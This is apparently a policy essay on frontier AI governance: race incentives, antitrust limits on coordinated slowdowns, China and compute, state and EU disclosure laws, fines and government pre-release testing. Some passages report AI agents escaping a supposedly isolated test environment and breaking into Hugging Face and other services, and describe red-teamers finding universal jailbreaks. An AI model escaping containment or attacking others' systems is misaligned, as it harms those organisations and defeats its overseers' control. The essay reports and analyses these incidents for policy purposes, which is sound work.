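Governments don't necessarily pressure the riskiest developer. They may choose the one with the most government contracts, or the one whose new model has just alarmed them, as in the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5. The example suggests that officials should ask which competitors would gain customers and take the lead while the penalised company is held back.

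### Slowing down alone or together

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

The worked example partly supports that argument, because if A alone is careful, its expected winnings fall from 40 to 20 and the public is slightly less safe. But any developer that thinks itself more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument, and the conclusion also suits its shareholders. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the organisers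 cited the February decision and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

Both accounts fit the facts. Either way, a promise to pause lasted less than three years at a company that advertises its caution, so governments shouldn't rely on such promises while competition is intense. A rule that bound every developer would remove competition as an excuse and make it easier to tell which companies had wanted to slow down.

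Companies could instead agree to slow down together, but US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow its progress so that safety measures could catch up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI, and Google DeepMind's chair, publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs, who want to represent other paying subscribers across the country, argue that the companies made an illegal deal that would reduce the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

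The plaintiffs also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several leading developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The employees were asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, so the statement is better evidence that they wanted public rules than that their employers had made a private deal. Publicly supporting an essay is also not the same as making a contract. Courts normally look for an actual agreement, because rivals can say similar things, or even act alike, without one.

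Huamani reports that the plaintiffs in the suit accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to companies deciding among themselves how fast everyone should go. This worry is reasonable, because an agreement to release fewer products could protect profits as well as people, and outsiders would struggle to tell which purpose it served.

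Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. Some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but the Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, likewise call the request a ruse.

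Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of their safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer's analysis of existing law, Miller argues that companies can already cooperate legally in several ways, with varying degrees of protection and oversight. Sharing a method for detecting attacks, for example, doesn't limit what anyone sells, but a joint decision to delay better products is much harder to defend. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether the law should treat such a slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection.

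The state can therefore help most by requiring the slowdown through a binding rule. A waiver would let companies negotiate the terms, giving them the opportunities for self-dealing that worry Hanley and Rao. A binding rule would let officials set the terms without any private agreement and, unlike a waiver, would cover a developer that refused to join.

### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

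Even a rule that covers the whole American industry doesn't bind developers in other countries, which is why Trump and others fear that restraint would give China the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which countries give up safety rules for speed.

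The worked example can represent this argument if A is American and B is Chinese. The assumptions that B is twice as dangerous and that the two start level would then need evidence. Suppose A starts well ahead, so that B wins only 20% of the time when both go fast and 40% when only A is careful. With the same risks as before, American restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 9.2%. Restraint would increase the chance of catastrophe only if it raised B's chance of winning above about 56%. The size of the lead and how much of it a given rule would use up therefore matter more than the mere existence of competition. The calculation leaves out the military and political consequences of a Chinese victory, which are much of what worries people who make this argument.

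Abiri replies that the Regulation Sacrifice depends on three false assumptions: that a lead gained through speed will last, that regulation greatly slows innovation, and that moving faster makes a country safer. Abiri disputes the first by citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A country that gave up its safeguards to gain such a lead would soon lose the lead as well.

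But rapid catching up also limits what American restraint can achieve, because a dangerous ability that one country delays may appear in the other a few months later. Abiri's evidence that regulation needn't slow innovation is weaker. Much of the research concerns environmental rules, which have generally had small effects on competitiveness, but a factory can usually absorb a few months' delay more easily than a company in a close technology race.

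Abiri's reply is most persuasive on safety. An American model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers Americans whether or not China is behind in AI, and a company gains nothing by being the first to lose control of its AI. But Abiri goes too far in claiming that deregulation guarantees the deployment of systems nobody can control.

### Chips, open models and copying

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The estimate compares two sites, not the countries' total computing power, but it suggests that Chinese developers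 would struggle to match the largest American training projects quickly.

CBS News reports that researchers say China's embrace of open-weight models is closing its capability gap with the United States. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it and remove its safeguards. The US government cannot use fines or contracts to recall such a model once people have downloaded it. American rules can therefore delay the most dangerous abilities only until an open model has them.

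Chinese developers may have caught up partly by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The technique is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

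This disagreement matters for the China argument. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models, slowing American development would slow them too, and the United States would lose less of its lead by holding back. If they mostly make their own advances, they could overtake during a long American pause. Unnamed sources aren't enough to establish which is true, and the US official had a reason to play down Chinese research.

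The government can also protect the lead by countering distillation, which doesn't require loosening any safety rules. American companies could limit suspicious bulk use of their models and share what they learn about it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies already do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. This kind of cooperation is easier for rivals because none of them loses customers by taking part.

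### Can governments lose their leverage?

As chips and methods spread, governments might eventually lose the choice between restraint and racing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments could become unable to restrain advanced AI even if they all wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to the development of more advanced AI.

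Barnett starts from a plan for restraint in which governments ban training above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into data centres they can monitor, restrict research that would make the limit useless, and inspect one another. The plan relies on training being harder to hide than running a finished model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a small cluster can run it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch far more hardware and would struggle to prove to each other that they had deleted every copy.

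Several developments could make this plan impossible to carry out. Smugglers and ordinary buyers could scatter chips too widely to track, or developers could learn to train a large model across many small sites. Better methods could bring dangerous training below the limit. Companies could become powerful enough to block new laws. Barnett lists 15 such developments and rates five almost impossible to reverse: continued improvement in algorithms, new kinds of AI that need less training, and the creation, release or independent spread of a catastrophically dangerous model. The four that Barnett considers reversible are mostly political, such as a refusal to allow inspections.

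The speed of algorithmic progress largely determines how long governments have to act. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 100 in a little over six years at the slow end of that range, or in about 20 months at the fast end. Governments could negotiate and build an inspection system in six years, but probably not in 20 months.

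The hardware evidence is more reassuring. Barnett concedes that most AI computing power still sits in relatively few large data centres and that a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. Huawei's limited output is consistent with this. But TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said in December 2026 that Huawei chips already handled substantial customer traffic for one of its models. This shows demand for a supply chain that Western governments don't control, though not that China can do without foreign chips, because running a model is easier than training one.

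Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and recommends acting early for that reason. But this reasoning would justify acting early at any date and could support almost any restriction. It works best for cheap measures that would be useful anyway, such as recording where large numbers of chips go, requiring developers to report dangerous abilities, and paying for research on ways to monitor chips. It is a much weaker argument for restricting research now, which would be costly and hard to enforce.

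The argument also concerns control that requires governments to be nearly certain that nobody is training a forbidden model. Barnett notes that the argument applies less directly to legal liability or reporting rules. The United States will still be able to fine a large American company, or withhold a contract from it, after chips have spread around the world. But those penalties will do less to prevent a catastrophe if many other groups can build the same model.

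### Britain's proposed common rules

On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the speech, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

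If the Compact succeeded, developers in competing countries would face similar demands, which would address the weakness of national rules. Its effect would depend on what happened to a country that ignored it. In the worked example, both firms would prefer that both be careful, but both go fast until a penalty makes speed unprofitable. A declaration of principles imposes no penalty, and without inspections no government could be sure that the others were following it.

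Even a weak agreement might reduce hostility, which lowers the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model without any punishment. Disclosing incidents is a sensible first step, since countries can warn each other about a failure without revealing how capable their best models are. Britain has not yet set an example with its own law. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. A domestic law would cover Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, without waiting for the United States or China to agree.

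## Fines and disclosure duties

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted laws that apply to frontier developers, but Britain has yet to pass an AI law. The state laws mainly require companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. EU officials can also examine a model and restrict its sale. A single state fine would be negligible for a leading developer, while the largest EU fine could cost it more than a billion dollars.

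### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it handles risks from using its own models internally. The law lets each developer choose its own policies on these topics. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change.

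With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to file a required report, misleading the public about risk and not following the company's own framework.

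SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but its penalty clause covers only large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model and hide an accident without risking this penalty. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so the federal government could override some of California's requirements for the companies that supply it.

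The law is stronger on retaliation, because it shifts the burden of proof to the company once a safety employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. She signed the final version in March 2026. The amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue test. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

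New York kept a much shorter deadline than California, requiring developers to disclose incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will share enforcement with the attorney general. That office can also write rules, which may matter more than the fines because the office could close some gaps without new legislation.

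Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). When the bill passed, Particle News reported that developers would have 72 hours to report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

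MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions and enforcement as nearly identical. OpenAI has endorsed this common approach as the basis for a national standard. The laws are easier for the industry to accept because they don't slow one American developer while its rivals carry on, but the fines for breaking them are also low.

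### The European Union

The EU AI Act imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses this risk. The developer must test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce any serious risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

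The Act doesn't define that delay in days. A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they will comply, sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Gao (2026) reports in Yicai's Chinese-language *EU AI regulation enters "substantive enforcement"* that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model and order corrective measures. Stan (2026) adds in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the limit is 3% for any company with turnover above €500 million.

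| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 | Duties in August 2025; enforcement in August 2026 |
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Similar to California | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit | Test models, reduce risks, keep documents for officials |
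| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | No fixed limit in the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | The state, much as in California | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | A separate maximum for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

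### What the fines are worth to a developer

Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. A developer with half of that would earn about $95,000 a minute, enough to pay California's maximum fine in 11 minutes.

A developer deciding whether to comply weighs the expected fine against the cost of obeying, which for a release decision is mainly the cost of delay. Suppose each day's delay costs this developer 5% of its daily revenue, or about $6.8 million, and skipping a promised safety test carries a 20% chance of the maximum fine. (Both percentages are invented.) If the fine is the developer's only reason to run the test, the last column shows the longest delay it will accept.

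| Fine | Time to earn it | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; New York, first violation) | 11 minutes | 42 minutes |
| $3 million (New York, later violations) | 32 minutes | 2 hours |
| $30 million (New York, later violations, before the amendment) | 5 hours | 21 hours |
| $1.5 billion (EU, 3% of turnover) | 11 days | 44 days |

Only the EU fine could plausibly change a release decision. New York's fines wouldn't have done so even before they were cut, so the cut matters less than it seems to. The EU figure is somewhat high, because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, when a fast-growing company would have earned less. But a percentage fine rises with revenue after a delay, while a fixed fine becomes a weaker deterrent every year the company grows.

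Fixed fines are also hardest on the smallest companies they cover. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would need nearly 18 hours to earn $1 million, a hundred times as long as one with $50 billion.

The state fines are better suited to duties that cost little. If a report costs $200,000 to prepare, a $1 million fine gives a company good reason to publish it, as long as officials are likely to notice when it is missing. They usually will, because anyone can check whether a report has been published. The same fine is too small to make a developer spend $40 million on tests, even if officials are certain to detect a violation.

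The EU's power to restrict a model may be a stronger threat than its fines. If the example developer earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, losing that market would cost it about $830 million a month, so two months of exclusion would cost more than the largest fine. This fits what Han and colleagues found, that when the prize for winning a race is large, penalties work by changing the developers' speed. But a company barred from selling a model in Europe could still use it internally or sell it elsewhere.

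### The first year of SB 53

SB 53's main purpose is to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues think California still needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents. Some of the paper's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

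The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues for starting with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Support from a free-market think tank suggests that disclosure can win backing from people who would oppose stricter controls.

Most of the largest developers had published frameworks before the law took effect, and much of the wording was hard to enforce. In the policies METR compared in December 2025, Amazon promised "appropriate safeguards" for any model that crossed a critical threshold, and Microsoft based its highest risk levels on whether a model gave a weapon-maker "meaningful uplift". A state lawyer would struggle to prove that a safeguard wasn't appropriate or that an uplift was meaningful. The policies also covered different dangers. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological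 weapons, while xAI's also covered loss of control.

The allegations so far concern OpenAI and come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). It said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

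The second dispute is over a much clearer promise. In its new framework for SB 53, published in May, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

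OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project says that framework contains no assessment of loss of control, a danger that OpenAI's agents had demonstrated in July. If that is right, the missing tiers are a substantive problem as well as a paperwork error.

Neither allegation is known to have led to a fine. If the attorney general proved the second one, the fine would depend on how a court counted violations. Counting each of the three reports as one violation would allow a maximum of $3 million. Counting the four missing tiers in each report separately would allow $12 million, which the example developer would earn in about two hours. Assigning the tiers would have cost OpenAI very little. The company may simply have read its duties differently, but the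 omission is also consistent with a low expected penalty.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised and combined form. Companies' incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

### Incidents that nobody had to report

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the most serious known incident of the year. OpenAI itself revealed the breach. It fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). State officials said it didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

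A model can escape and attack another company without creating any duty to report, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if it clearly raises catastrophic risk and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it.

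The same definition covers the theft of model weights only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell California until someone had been hurt as a result, when the warning would have lost most of its value.

Legislators chose some of these limits. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments restricted certain incidents to those that actually cause harm and reduced the maximum fine from $10 million. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, says Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake by vetoing Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, and signing this one.

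OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Constantin reports that the company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Its proposed definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, which would probably have included the Hugging Face breach. The definition might miss a model that defeated its developer's internal controls without involving anyone else's systems, although OpenAI separately proposed stronger protection against that danger.

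Pressure on OpenAI came instead from 15 other states, which demanded answers about the breach in August (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In their letter, they accused the company of failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The states could ask about the breach because OpenAI had disclosed it voluntarily, and companies that expect such a response may disclose less.

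### How the EU has used its powers

The EU AI Office began using its new powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as September 1 and says that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright. No fine or order to withdraw a model is known to have followed.

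Under Article 101 of the Act, a company that ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer, or refuses access for an evaluation faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the underlying rules. This makes concealment less attractive, because a company can't lower the maximum fine it faces by withholding evidence.

The Code of Practice gives companies a reason to cooperate before any investigation starts. A developer that signs can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, whereas one that doesn't sign has to justify its own methods. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. Signing can therefore make a heavy fine less likely, but it doesn't lower the 3% maximum or guarantee leniency.

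In return, signatories give officials something more precise to check. METR notes that the Code requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached. This makes it harder for a company to wait until a model is finished and then define "dangerous" as slightly worse than that model.

Incident reporting is a weak point in Europe too, and the AI Office can't use its powers on incidents it hasn't heard about. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that uncertainty about the scope of the duty may lead companies to report too little. It says that OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, a member of the European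 Parliament who helped lead work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

### Do disclosure laws reward weak promises?

California fines developers for breaking safety promises that they write themselves, which gives companies a small incentive to promise less or to make promises too vague to enforce. For example, it was easy to notice that OpenAI's numbered tiers were missing, but a vaguer commitment would have been much harder to challenge.

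Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", while catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that without a systematic way to check companies, enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year supports that prediction, because a nonprofit and journalists did the checking that led to both public allegations.

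Defenders of the law reply that publication has effects beyond the fine. Brookings argues that the law turns an abstract debate about safety into a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. A judge in a negligence case has to decide what precautions a careful developer would have taken. If seven large developers publish that they run a certain test, the eighth will find it hard to call the test unreasonable. An insurer could charge more to a company that doesn't run it, and a rival could point out the omission to customers.

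This reply is sound in principle, but it works only if the frameworks are specific enough to compare. If all eight companies promise only "appropriate safeguards", the judge learns nothing about proper care and the insurer has no basis for charging one of them more. Weak promises could help a careless company in court, which could show that its competitors had promised no more. There is little evidence yet that courts or insurers are using the published frameworks this way.

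*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that Illinois's audits check whether a company complies with its own standards. The audits should therefore make broken promises much easier to detect, but a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year and might then advertise the result.

The Code of Practice limits how vague a company's promises can be by requiring measurable tiers, but it leaves the company free to choose tests that suit its models. A state could add the same requirement to a disclosure law without writing detailed technical rules. Companies could still set their thresholds too high, but outsiders could see and compare them.

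## Government access to models before release

Disclosure laws mostly give officials a company's own account of its model. In Britain and the United States, government testers also examine new models directly, often before release. Neither country makes developers allow this, although bills in Congress would require some tests.

### How a test works

A developer begins by giving the testers access to its model, sometimes without the usual safeguards. With safeguards on, a model may refuse to attack a practice network, and the testers won't learn whether it could have succeeded. For example, UK AISI's 2026 tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used a version without the cyber safeguards on the company's generally released models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Developers could also face probing questions from American officials about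 a model's design, its training data and the results of their own red-teaming, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The testers then measure what the model can do. UK AISI tests hacking with tasks that each require a particular skill, at four levels of difficulty. It also uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. CAISI has measured software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics as well as hacking. Testers examine safeguards separately, by searching for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting around a model's safety rules.

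Some government testing of models is quick. UK AISI and CAISI published preliminary results on a Chinese model, Kimi K3, a week after its release. The American scheme that began in 2026 allows up to 30 days.

The developer receives the findings and decides what to do about them. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes companies working with the institute to strengthen their safeguards before and after release. But because the testing is voluntary, a developer can disagree with the findings, or accept them and release the model anyway. California's disclosure law doesn't require developers to follow outside evaluators' advice either.

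### What the tests have found

UK AISI tested more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, from November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested, and a few hours of expert work is a small obstacle for a foreign intelligence service. Government testers probably deserve some of the credit for the improvement in safeguards, but companies also employ their own red-teamers.

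The hacking results are more worrying. UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of the institute's hardest narrow tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to solve a reverse-engineering task that might take a human expert 12 hours. It also completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in two of ten attempts. No model completed a simulated attack on industrial control systems.

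Such results go out of date within months. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model had completed a realistic simulated attack on a company from start to finish. By late July, four publicly released models had completed one such simulation, The Last Ones, and the best succeeded in seven of ten attempts. A government that tested models once a year would have missed the change.

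CAISI's record is much harder to judge. Its early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for informing the public about the tests. CAISI later stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models it has tested since then, or how many flaws developers fixed because of its work.

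### Mythos Preview and the June order

Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that Mythos Preview, an early version of its most advanced model, had on its own found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could use such flaws to break into many computers, but defenders could use the model to find and fix them first. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* describes the executive order that followed as an attempt to strengthen US defences as models like Mythos exposed the country's weaknesses.

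Trump was due to sign a first version of the AI executive order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, raised concerns (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). Trump said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026).

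Axios reports that some of those involved wanted compulsory testing, but Sacks secured a voluntary scheme that applied only to advanced models. It gave the government less time for testing than the earlier draft, which had allowed up to 90 days. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, also pushed for a clause ruling out compulsory licences.

Trump signed the new version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. The Federal Register's text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design a process with four steps:

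1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, decides with the help of a classified test of the model's hacking ability.
3. If the order covers the model, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
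4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day limit covers only the time until the trusted partners receive the model, so the public may have to wait longer. The order also sets no deadline for the NSA's decision or for the choice of partners. Its test covers only hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the scheme.

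A secret test makes it harder for developers to train a model that scores just below the threshold, and it avoids telling foreign governments what the NSA considers dangerous. But it also prevents developers from working out in advance whether the order covers their models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. The extra review would take time, however.

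Under the licensing clause, nothing in the testing section authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. A later clause expressly preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so the government could still restrict a model through export controls, as it did with two of Anthropic's models that same month.

### The unpublished framework

The Trump administration finalised a framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The framework was final by August 3, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with companies on August 4.

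The public had still not seen the testing framework in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that remained unclear, including which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether developers could still share models with foreign governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

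*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing The Telegraph, reports that the administration has dropped its request that developers withhold new models from UK AISI until release. This partly answers one of Conner's questions.

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray similarly describes the framework as voluntary in form but with mandatory implications. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that the order has no penalty for staying out, but a developer that does so may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become a trusted partner.

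Fear of a harsher measure may matter even more. The developer with $50 billion in annual revenue from the earlier example lost 5% of its daily revenue for each day of delay, so a 30-day wait would cost it about $205 million. If officials could respond to a refusal by ordering a 30-day withdrawal of a model that earns half the developer's revenue, the order would cost it about $2.05 billion. The developer should accept the wait if refusing would raise the chance of such an order by more than ten percentage points. These figures are invented, but after the events of June, a developer could reasonably think the chance was that high, even if no official had threatened it.

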